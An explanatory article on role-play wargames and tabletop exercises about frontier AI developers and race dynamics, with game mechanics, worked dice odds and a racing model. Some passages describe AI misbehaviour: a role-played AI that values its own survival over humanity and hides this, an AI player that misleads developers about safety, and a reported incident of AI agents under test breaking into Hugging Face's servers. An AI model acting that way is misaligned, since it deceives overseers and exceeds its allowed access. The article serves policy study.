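# Wargames and tabletop exercises in which players represent frontier AI developers

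## What are these exercises, and what do they put to the test?

Since 2017, researchers have run games in which people play the leaders of companies racing to build very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Other players represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and sometimes one player represents the AI itself. The companies are frontier AI developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several developers have publicly promised to hold back, or to add protections, if their systems show certain signs of danger. The games are an inexpensive way to explore what might happen to these promises when a rival is close behind.

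A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion game, usually a few hours long, in which people play roles and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. In emergency planning, according to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Tabletop exercises*, members of an emergency team meet informally and talk through what each of them would do. A wargame adds players with conflicting goals, whose decisions change the situation everyone faces next. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, trace military wargames to late eighteenth-century Prussia and note that later versions also covered diplomacy, nuclear escalation and cyber operations. The AI games are wargames in this loose sense, and most are also tabletop exercises.

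They are also fairly small. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players answer questions about a prompt, but their answers don't change anything. A full-scale wargame runs for days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year or longer to plan. Tabletop exercises are less detailed than full-scale wargames so that they can be played in an afternoon.

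When a player announces a move, such as a chief executive poaching a rival's best researchers, somebody has to decide what happens. This is called adjudication. In small games it is done by the facilitator, the person who runs the session, who may rely on judgement, a written rule or dice. Some games give the job to a separate group, the white cell, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering the game. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes in the early AI games depended heavily on the facilitator's own "world model", meaning that person's beliefs about AI and politics. They held a debrief after each game partly so that players could dispute the rulings. A facilitator who believes that hurried development produces unsafe AI will tend to run games in which hurried developers do badly, whether or not they would in reality.

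### Games, scenarios and forecasts

People often mention these games alongside *AI 2027*, a written scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival through the arrival of AI that outperforms people at everything, and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. In a written scenario like this, one group of writers chooses every side's moves, so if OpenBrain ignores a warning, that is because the writers thought it likely or wanted to show what would follow.

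A forecaster says what will probably happen, ideally with a date or probability that others can later check. Scenario planners look for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely, as Shell did before the 1973 oil crisis. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is partly a forecast. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and in a note added in November 2025, the group explained that 2027 was its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), while its median estimates were somewhat later.

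No single person controls how a game unfolds. The player running a company commits to a move without knowing the rival's, the facilitator rules on the result, and the outcome may surprise everyone present. The result suggests what could follow from an assumed situation. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post urging such exercises for AI, cites a political example. In May and June 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, ran five exercises in which 175 participants played out an authoritarian presidency. The organisers wanted to see what might follow if one candidate won the coming election, and stated that they made no prediction about who would win.

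Some writers blur these categories. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how competition undermines AI safety, includes *AI 2027* among several "wargame narratives" that underscore the danger of racing. The story can illustrate that danger well, but it is weak evidence for it because its writers decided how the race would go.

### The promise and the pressure on it

A conditional safety commitment is a developer's promise to take a stated protective step if a stated danger sign appears. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its newest model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will not release the model until it has safeguards that outside testers have tried and failed to break. Developers publish such promises in documents known collectively as safety frameworks.

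The company gives up nothing by keeping the rule until it gets a bad test result. Suppose the safeguards then need four months of work. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind it, so a four-month wait could let the nearest one take the lead. The company alone would bear that loss, while everyone would share any gain in safety. If the rival then released a comparable model without safeguards, there might be hardly any gain. An executive who reasons this way can break the rule and sincerely believe that nobody is worse off for it. Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure to move faster and spend less on safety because others might get there first.

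*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which pairs of anonymous participants each represented a company in a technological race. They chose SAFE or UNSAFE development over at least five rounds and ten on average, and whoever had made the most development steps at the end won. The paper reports that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. The set-up is deliberately simple, and two strangers choosing between labelled options are very different from company leaders making real decisions, but the result suggests that the temptation to develop unsafely is strongest for the company that trails.

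Governments can add to the pressure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the race, documents how widely racing is supported. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, and the American AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. A government that holds this view has a motive to pressure a domestic company that pauses, and the company can cite patriotism as a reason not to pause. A company that keeps its word also cannot easily confirm that its competitors are keeping theirs. Nuclear programmes leave traces that inspectors can find, whereas *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that AGI development takes place inside commercial clouds, where outsiders struggle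 to monitor it.

### From a three-person role-play to the games of 2026

Games in which players represent AI developers began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried out a three-player role-play about the future of AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin and his collaborators ran free-form games in which players picked their own roles and took any action they could think of, and the facilitator worked out the consequences. By early 2020 they had held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each.

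Free-form play produced so many different stories that patterns were hard to find, so the designers gave the game more structure. It became the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. This version had two teams for states, two for technology companies, and eight fixed seats, including the chief executive and the head of the AI lab at both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent. Online play began in 2020. Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play, and four of the games were for AI companies. Most of the published findings about how developer players behave come from these 43 games.

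The exercise behind *AI 2027* came instead from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the scenario's main page, approximately 25 tabletop exercises informed the text. The project's *About Us* page puts that number at "more than a dozen" and the total at over 30, though the figures may come from different dates. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play opens in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group chose that moment because it is the last one in the story that feels to them anything like a robust prediction. Because the exercises informed the scenario, and the scenario now sets the starting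 position and the pace of technical progress, a session that ends much as *AI 2027* does is poor independent support for it.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which he played the AI among a dozen people around a conference table. Each half-hour round covered a few months. He first rolled dice for his character's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. The AI Futures Project hopes to reach far more people with an online version. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, it advertised for a developer to build one in which language models would play the other characters, with the eventual aim of millions of players.

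Others have borrowed the idea. Ω Labs, a members' community space, hosts its own sessions, and its *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* describes them as an attempt to build the most plausible continuation of the story. Contrary Research made a version for a company retreat, with no dice and an AI as game master. Its secret briefing for the developer team, *OpenBrain*, tells players to keep the technical lead, grow revenue, stay free from regulation and keep their best people. None of those goals concerns safety, so a player who pauses for safety's sake is working against the briefing.

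The largest game with named developers on public record is probably The Endgame, which the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, apparently early in 2026. It is a megagame, a game with dozens of players in many teams. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who took part, about 40 people played three rounds with no limits on resources, so the OpenAI team could release a new model just by declaring that it had. Phoenix planned to present the game to AI executives at a conference and then retire it.

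The Long Game Project, which publishes a series of such games, based a newer exercise on the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise's published findings are about what investigators could prove afterwards. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) reuses the exercise to compare methods of adjudication, with fixed scripts instead of players who react.

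| Game | Who runs it | Who is played | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity founded in 2022 | Two technology companies, two states | Papers by Avin and colleagues and Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| AI Futures exercise | AI Futures Project | A developer's chief executive, the US president, China, the AI and others | A short description; players' accounts, such as Adler's |
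| AI 2027 community sessions | Ω Labs | A developer's leadership and safety team, the US government, China, press and public, the AIs | An event notice |
| Contrary Sim | Contrary Research | OpenBrain and four other teams | The game's website, with a team briefing |
| The Endgame | D. Scott Phoenix | OpenAI, Anthropic, investors, the public, governments, the AI | A playtester's notes |
| Hugging Face exercise | Long Game Project | A lab, rival labs, investigators, sceptics, a platform, a regulator, future AI agents | An exercise report, reused in *Thumb on the scale* |

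Many AI exercises do not centre on a developer role. RAND, an American research institute, has run one such series, called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten more sessions, with 119 participants, about an AI-designed virus. Exercises like these can show how officials might react to a company's failure, but not how the company came to fail.

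### Four purposes, and the claims each can support

Organisers run these games to teach, explore possibilities, forecast or rehearse, and a game that works well for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

Intelligence Rising exists mainly to teach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify it that way, adding that its open-ended rules also make it useful for exploring futures. One of CSER's stated aims for the game is to make radically transformative AI, the most advanced level of AI in the game, feel more plausible to policy teams and students. A teaching game should be judged by whether players learned something, which is why the team surveys them before and after. By their own account, the designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and cause trouble unless governments act early. When governments in the game fall behind, that result comes partly from the rules and cannot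 count as a discovery.

A single session can be enough for exploration. If one group of informed players stumbles into a crisis that nobody had thought of, the crisis is worth thinking about, however rarely it comes up again. The early games deliberately encouraged such surprises. Avin and colleagues suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player gave only a 10 per cent chance of happening. This helps players find surprises, but it means that the frequency of outcomes in the games can't be used to estimate how likely they are. Finding out what causes what takes repeated runs that differ in one respect, and free play makes that difficult. *Thumb on the scale* points out that once players react to a ruling, their reactions also change what happens next, so a later outcome can't be attributed to that ruling alone.

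Some research supports using role-play to forecast. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices did badly at predicting decisions in conflicts when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups that took on the roles and interacted came much closer to the decisions the real parties had made. Interaction seems to add something that thinking alone lacks, and an AI race, with a few powerful actors in conflict and large changes expected, fits the conditions under which forecasters recommend the method. But those researchers could compare the role-plays with real decisions. Nobody can yet do that for a race to superhuman AI, so the claim that real developers will drop their safety promises under pressure is a forecast, whichever sort of game it comes from.

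In a rehearsal, people practise their own jobs. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon that April with 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including OpenAI and Google. The executives took part as themselves, but the exercise was about the Army's defences rather than their employers' safety promises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that also come close to rehearsal, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played Cabinet members. Safety drills, in which a developer practises its own response to a dangerous finding, are also rehearsals. A rehearsal can reveal that a particular team does not know whom to call, or that a procedure takes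 three days when the plan allowed one. Such findings about an organisation hold whether or not anyone believes the scenario.

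## How does a session run for the people playing a developer?

Whether a developer player can keep a safety promise depends a good deal on the rules for how long a turn lasts, what resources research requires, and which moves the company can hide from its rivals. Intelligence Rising has fixed rules for much of this, while the AI Futures Project's exercise leaves most of it to conversation and the facilitator's judgement.

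No complete rulebook for either game appears to be public. The closest to one for Intelligence Rising is *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of eight slides for briefing new players. The designers' papers explain some of the game's mechanics. The AI Futures Project offers a short description of its own exercise and a form for people who want to run a session. Players' accounts and notices for local sessions add details, which don't always match.

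### Intelligence Rising, turn by turn

Two teams play states and two play technology companies. In the briefing slides these are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though some sessions have had Microsoft or Baidu instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most sessions had 8 to 12 players, so two or three people usually play a company's entire leadership. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) shows players at a table covered with cards and dice, while online groups use shared slides and the chat service Discord. The designers tried other roles when the game was still free-form. They found that players with no advanced AI research and no authority to govern it had few moves and rarely changed how a game ended. Leaving those roles out keeps the game small, but a developer team then answers to no board, staff or campaigners unless the facilitator chooses to voice them.

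Each turn represents two years of game time. According to CSER, a session takes about four hours and often covers 10 to 14 years, which would be five to seven turns, but the slides give four to six rounds of roughly half an hour each. In the opening round, each team has ten minutes to get into character, go to its "headquarters", agree on a strategy and choose its first moves.

In each turn, the teams first negotiate, openly or in private. Each team then commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, rolling dice for those that might fail, and describes the result. A company that makes a deal with a rival can therefore find out whether the rival kept it only after the moves are resolved, and it may never find out.

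Each team can take two policy actions a turn, at least one of which must be public. The actions can be anything the players can describe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the examples of Alphabet opening research centres in Europe and Africa and Tencent recruiting through its popular video games. Because of the limit, a company that uses one action to lobby for safety rules has only one left for poaching a rival's researchers.

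The company also decides what to research by dividing its "AI talent" among projects. In this game, the term covers data and computing power as well as people. Players must assign all their talent every turn, so a developer can't pause by leaving its researchers idle. To hold back, players have to move talent to safety projects or to products that use technology the company already has.

The projects sit on a technology tree, a chart in which finishing one technology unlocks the next. In the 2019 version, the options multiplied so quickly that some players chose at random or took whatever looked good enough. Avin and colleagues suspected that real companies might have the same trouble if AI progress becomes fast and unpredictable. Later versions have two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.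 At the top of the tree's four levels, basic research leads to two possible systems that count as radically transformative AI (RTAI). One is AGI, which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together could do what an AGI does.

Successful projects make the team stronger. Among the sample cards in the slides, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. A company that makes an early breakthrough therefore has more talent for the next one. Some applications also come with "concerns", which are harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to reduce.

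Each team has a budget and three kinds of power to spend on policy actions. Soft power is for shaping public opinion, attracting staff and influencing laws, cyber power is for hacking and defending against hackers, and hard power is military force. All four teams share one score for global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mostly because nobody has dealt with the concerns or because the United States and China have been acting against each other. An American election takes place every second turn. A dice roll decides the result after the facilitator has taken into account factors such as the economy and civil unrest, so a company that has spent four years winning over one administration may have to start again with another.

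A company can also hide its research allocation, one of its policy actions, or both, and the facilitator then tells that company's team its results privately.

A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if its budget or one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if somebody develops a transformative system with insufficient safety measures, which a final dice roll usually decides. The slides give no way for all four teams to win together, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. A company that helps a rival build safe AI may have prevented a disaster, but under the written rules it hasn't won. Some of the racing in these games may therefore come from players trying to win the game.

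In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which drew on the growing research on frontier AI policy. Its name suggests a counterpart to the technology tree, with ready-made policies for teams to pursue. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the games that used it out of their analysis, so their findings come from sessions in which players had to invent their own policies. This matters for at least one finding, that players in government teams struggled to think of effective regulation. A list of options might well have helped them, and a company facing better regulators might have behaved differently.

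*agi development role playing game*, a forum post by someone who had played Intelligence Rising, sets out rules for their own version, with 8 to 20 people and five rounds that each cover three years. Each group can take one private action and up to two public ones per round. This version adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and gives each group secret goals and weaknesses.

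### One turn from the developer's seat

In this illustrative turn, with invented numbers, two people play Alphabet, one as chief executive and the other as head of the AI lab. It is the fourth turn, global stability is down to 3, and the company needs one more breakthrough before it can attempt RTAI. It has six units of talent, plenty of money, some soft power and weak cyber defences. Last turn it promised the American team that it would put as much talent into safety as into developing more advanced AI.

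The two players know every public move so far, the stability score and which technologies are open. Tencent announced no research last turn, but every team has to assign all its talent, so Tencent must have been working on something in private. Alphabet can't tell whether it was a safety project or the same breakthrough.

Alphabet can hide things too. It could use its public action to announce a joint safety institute with the American government while secretly putting all six units into the breakthrough, and from outside it would still seem to be keeping its promise. The main danger is a successful hack by another team, which Alphabet's weak cyber defences make more likely. It could use its other action to improve those defences, but then it couldn't use that action to recruit.

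Keeping the promise would reduce Alphabet's chance of a breakthrough by an amount that depends on the dice rules. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent gave a project one die, and in the slides a 5 or 6 counts as a success, a one-in-three chance. If both rules apply and one success is enough for the breakthrough, the chance of achieving it with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)^*n*. That is 91 per cent with all six units on the breakthrough, and 70 per cent if Alphabet keeps its promise and moves three units to safety.

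Keeping the promise lowers the chance of success more when the project is harder. If the facilitator asks for two successes, six dice produce them 65 per cent of the time and three dice only 26 per cent, a drop of 39 percentage points instead of 21. If the breakthrough also brings an extra unit of talent, as on the sample language-model card, failing leaves Alphabet with one die fewer next turn than succeeding would.

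In return, Alphabet gets a better chance that its own RTAI will be safe, but an unsafe system from Tencent would still make everyone lose. Alphabet could publish its safety research and hope that Tencent uses it, or ask the American team to put some of its own talent into safety so that Alphabet can put more into the breakthrough.

Suppose the two players split their talent evenly, and the safety project succeeds but the breakthrough fails. The facilitator then announces, as the rules allow, that a laboratory outside the game has made the same discovery and published it. Alphabet has kept its promise, but the technology is now available to everyone anyway. A player who has experienced this might well be less willing to hold back in the next game, even though the facilitator could have ruled the other way.

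### The AI Futures Project's exercise

This exercise starts near the end of the race, usually in April 2027, just after the Chinese theft. The notice for a session at Ω Labs in Montreal, which credits the design to the AI Futures Project, gives a start date of January 2028 instead. By then a leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the company's best engineers, and matches human experts in a growing range of other tasks.

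Roles vary between sessions. In Montreal, players represented the leading company's leadership, its safety team, the American government, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Adler sat opposite a US president and a chief of staff, next to one person who represented the whole AI safety community. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, a Munich organiser called Parzival offered roles as named people and organisations, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Xi Jinping, *The New York Times*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the American start-up Safe Superintelligence, as well as o5, apparently a future OpenAI model.

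Because of these differences, two sessions of nominally the same exercise can put quite different pressure on the leading company to break its safety promise. In Munich, the trailing companies had their own players, who could catch up, cheat or offer a deal. The Montreal notice lists only one developer. The facilitator, whom the notice calls "Reality", controls everyone without a player, and so decides how close any American rival is and whether it would take advantage of a pause.

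The half-hour rounds usually cover one to three months. Parzival's session had ten-minute turns of one month each, beginning in May 2027. Players had a third of the usual time to consult a safety team, call the president and negotiate with China before committing the company to a course of action. The shorter turns probably make players more likely to continue what the company was already doing.

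Within a round, players say what their characters do, talk to one another and try to reach their goals. The public descriptions mention no limit on the number of actions, no scores for money or power and no conditions for winning. According to the notice for the Montreal session, players should behave as the real actor would, given what that actor knows and wants. The facilitator rules on contested actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Dice also determine what the AI character wants at the start, as they did for Adler. They don't seem to determine technical progress, which in his session followed the pace of *AI 2027*. A developer player there doesn't have to gamble on a breakthrough and mainly decides what to do with AI that keeps improving.

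The AI Futures Project says most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. Governments sometimes leave power to the leading company. Every session includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. The group gives no counts for these outcomes.

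### What the two designs can show

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer roles | Two companies, usually two or three players each | The leading company, sometimes with a separate safety team; rivals in some sessions |
| Length of a turn | Two years | Usually one to three months |
| Time covered | Often 10 to 14 years | At most about two years, with half-hour rounds |
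| What a company can do | Two policy actions and a research allocation | Whatever its players propose and the facilitator accepts |
| Progress in AI | Depends on talent and dice | Follows the pace of *AI 2027* |
| The AI itself | A technology to unlock | A character with a player |
| Winning | Set conditions | No published conditions |

The length of a turn matters most when a company promises to pause. Suppose again that a company needs four months to fix its safeguards and its nearest rival is three months behind. In the AI Futures exercise, those four months take two to four rounds, and players can watch the rival catch up. In Intelligence Rising, a turn covers two years, so the whole episode fits inside one. Teams that reach the same technology in the same turn have in effect tied, and a company that holds its system back for a turn has paused for two years. Few real commitments require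 a pause that long. The shorter rounds better test the pauses companies might actually make, though a player who agrees to one lives with it for only an hour or two.

Long turns are better at showing how a company arrives at its final decision. Intelligence Rising players can spend years of game time building trust, hiring and neglecting safety, and they face that decision with the consequences of those choices. The AI Futures exercise starts with the Chinese theft and the technical lead already in place, so its developer team can't go back and sign an agreement in 2025.

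Both games also assume that AI advances quickly. The designers of Intelligence Rising made progress faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to consider that it might come sooner than expected. They later found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was more accurate. But neither game reveals much about how a developer would treat its promises if the technology stalled for a decade, when rivals might be further behind or investors less patient.

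Fixed rules show a team what it gives up for safety when it moves three dice, and they let a facilitator put the same choice to another team. But the designers decide how much a team has to give up. Safety research in Intelligence Rising competes for the same talent as research into more advanced AI, while in a real company some safety work also improves the product, and some of the people who do it wouldn't otherwise be building stronger models. If the game overstates what developers give up for safety, it will also overstate how often they skimp on it.

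Free discussion lets players make arguments that the designers did not anticipate. When different players represent leadership and the safety team, one can recommend a pause and the other can refuse it in front of everyone. Most company teams in Intelligence Rising settle such disagreements among two or three people, if they arise, although the 2019 version gave the chief executive and the head of the lab separate character sheets. Avin and colleagues noticed that the heads of rival labs sometimes formed alliances with each other. The drawback of free discussion is that the facilitator's beliefs determine how damaging a pause is, so another facilitator could make the same pause look harmless or ruinous.

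The developer players' position depends heavily on whether someone plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, nobody does. Advanced AI is a technology that a team completes on the technology tree, and the danger comes mostly from one roll at the end. In the AI Futures exercise, the company works with an AI character that has its own goals and becomes more capable every round, including at building its successors. The developer players have to decide how far to rely on it. If they ask it whether the next model is safe, the person playing the AI may have good reason to mislead them.

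Adler, who played the AI, admits that he wasn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably worse than a real one's. If the people playing the company catch the AI lying or persuade it to cooperate, they have only done so with another human player.

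## How do the games decide whether an advanced AI system is safe?

Nobody knows how hard it will be to make a superhuman AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, so each game's designer has to make up an answer. Several games use dice, but they differ in when the dice are rolled and how much research changes the odds. These choices largely determine what a developer player gains by keeping a safety promise.

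### One roll for every system

In Intelligence Rising, a team rolls for safety when it deploys RTAI at the end of the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "AI safety" to mean alignment, so the roll determines whether the system has the wrong goals and doesn't cover what people might do with a system that obeys them. Several teams often deploy RTAI in the same final turn, and each then rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the ending is bad for everyone, including teams whose own systems passed.

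The odds of passing do not appear to be public. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* gives a dice rule for ordinary actions but none for RTAI, and the designers' papers contain no threshold either. The designers acknowledge that the three facilitators differed somewhat in how they decided how safe an advanced system was. Two teams with the same safety research may therefore have faced different odds in different sessions, and any tally of safe endings would partly reflect who ran the game.

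Even when the players have agreed to slow down until safety is verifiable, and nobody has cheated, the facilitator typically still rolls dice before narrating the ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the roll represents the difficulty of governing AI globally and of finding robust technical solutions. They also write that everyone should find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice. In almost all their games, before rolling, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay, but no team chose to delay for safety reasons.

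### What a team gains from its own safety research

As an invented example, suppose that three teams deploy RTAI in the same turn and each system has a probability *p* = 0.8 of being safe. If the rolls are independent, the chance that all *n* systems are safe is *p*^*n*, or 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Each system is probably safe, but there is about an even chance that at least one is not.

If one team raises its system's chance of being safe from 0.8 to 0.9 and the other two stay at 0.8, the joint chance becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, a gain of 6.4 points. The same improvement would add only 2.5 points if the other two systems were at 0.5, so a team's safety research raises the joint chance less when its rivals' systems are less likely to be safe. If the team publishes its research and all three systems reach 0.9, the joint chance rises to 0.729, a gain of 21.7 points.

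Sharing can make safety research worthwhile even for a team that only wants to win. In the earlier example, Alphabet had six units of talent and needed one success for a breakthrough. Suppose now that the breakthrough would let it deploy at once, and that two rivals are certain to deploy this turn. Alphabet wins if it makes the breakthrough and all three systems are safe. Suppose also that spending three units of talent on safety research always raises a system's chance of being safe from 0.8 to 0.9. The breakthrough odds below follow from the earlier dice rules, but the safety odds are invented.

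| What happens | Alphabet makes the breakthrough | All three systems are safe | Alphabet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet puts all six units on the breakthrough | 91% | 51% | 47% |
| Alphabet puts three units on safety and keeps the results | 70% | 58% | 41% |
| Alphabet puts three units on safety and all three teams use the results | 70% | 73% | 51% |
| A rival does the safety research and all three teams use it | 91% | 73% | 67% |

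Private safety research makes Alphabet less likely to win than no safety research at all. Shared research makes it more likely to win, and Alphabet does best if a rival does the work. Each team would prefer that another team do the safety research, but if they all wait, they all end up on the first row. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this shared research the safety "commons". They expect some companies and states to free-ride on it but still think it important that others contribute.

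The third row's assumption about how quickly research spreads is also optimistic. A developer may keep safety findings secret because they would reveal how its models work. Other developers may overlook published findings, lack the skill to use them, or run out of time to adapt them to a different system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give all these as reasons why some developers would reach the last stage far ahead of others on safety. To reflect this, a facilitator might let research help everyone if it is published early but hardly anyone if it is published in the final turn. Players who knew this would have a reason to start sooner.

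### A model of the race

The reasoning behind this kind of safety check is clearest in a small mathematical model from the Future of Humanity Institute, where Intelligence Rising later took shape. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows a team down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

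A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The teams have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win gains it *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

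ε*se*/μ = ε/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

When μ/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams (*n* = 2), μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and disaster follows half the time. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2. With two teams and half the enmity (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety.

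The results change when the teams can see each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader has safety level *s* and is Δ ahead of the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which is also its expected value from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 per cent of the time.

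In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if that is more than 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. Putting sample values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Sample values | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
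| Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Weak teams that don't know they are weak have no special reason to gamble, and a leader can't see a close rival that would make it hurry. Whether it is then safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the parameter values, as the last row shows. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which would reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

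Players in Intelligence Rising know how many units of talent they have and can see any research their rivals do in public, which puts them in the model's more dangerous conditions. The 2013 paper suggested that real AI researchers were close to the safest condition, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers today can compare their systems' scores on public benchmarks, so they probably know more than researchers did then, and the game's openness may be the more realistic assumption.

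Intelligence Rising also differs from the model by counting every system that a team deploys. In the model, the race ends when one team wins and only that team's safety matters, and extra teams add risk by making everyone hurry. In the game, each extra team that deploys a system also adds another roll that can go wrong, so a final turn in which many teams deploy is dangerous even if none of them has cut safety.

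### Goals drawn by dice

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the person playing the AI rolls dice at the start to draw its goals from a range that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. The exercise has no published roll at the end to decide whether the AI is safe. Adler says the opening roll represents ignorance. He and the exercise's designers believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful ones might or might not happen to share human values.

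The odds for this draw don't appear to be public either, although people other than the designers have run the exercise. *AGI Animals Wargame*, an exercise on AI and animal welfare, was written after its organisers ran the original once without changes. Without the odds, an outsider can't tell whether a session that ended with a hostile AI had an unlucky draw or a typical one.

Drawing the AI's goals allows for a danger that a safe-or-unsafe roll leaves out. Adler's self-preserving AI wasn't evil, and it could have behaved just like a well-aligned system until it had to choose between its own survival and humanity's good. Company players who tested it for obvious misconduct might have found none.

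In Intelligence Rising, a team can improve its odds of building a safe system by completing safety technologies. The public descriptions of the AI Futures exercise contain no rule for how much a given amount of safety research changes the AI's goals, or how likely a test is to expose them. If the safety team spends a month looking for signs of deception, the facilitator and the AI player decide what it finds.

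However, the drawn goals let players test a conditional safety commitment in a fairly realistic form. The AI might lie to an engineer in one round and the safety team might notice in the next. A promise to pause would then apply, and the leadership would have to keep it or explain why not. In Intelligence Rising, the published rules include no test that a team can run on RTAI before deploying it. Players could propose one as a policy action, but the facilitator would have to invent the result. Otherwise the team knows how much safety research it has done but sees no danger sign before the roll, so a promise that depends on one never takes effect.

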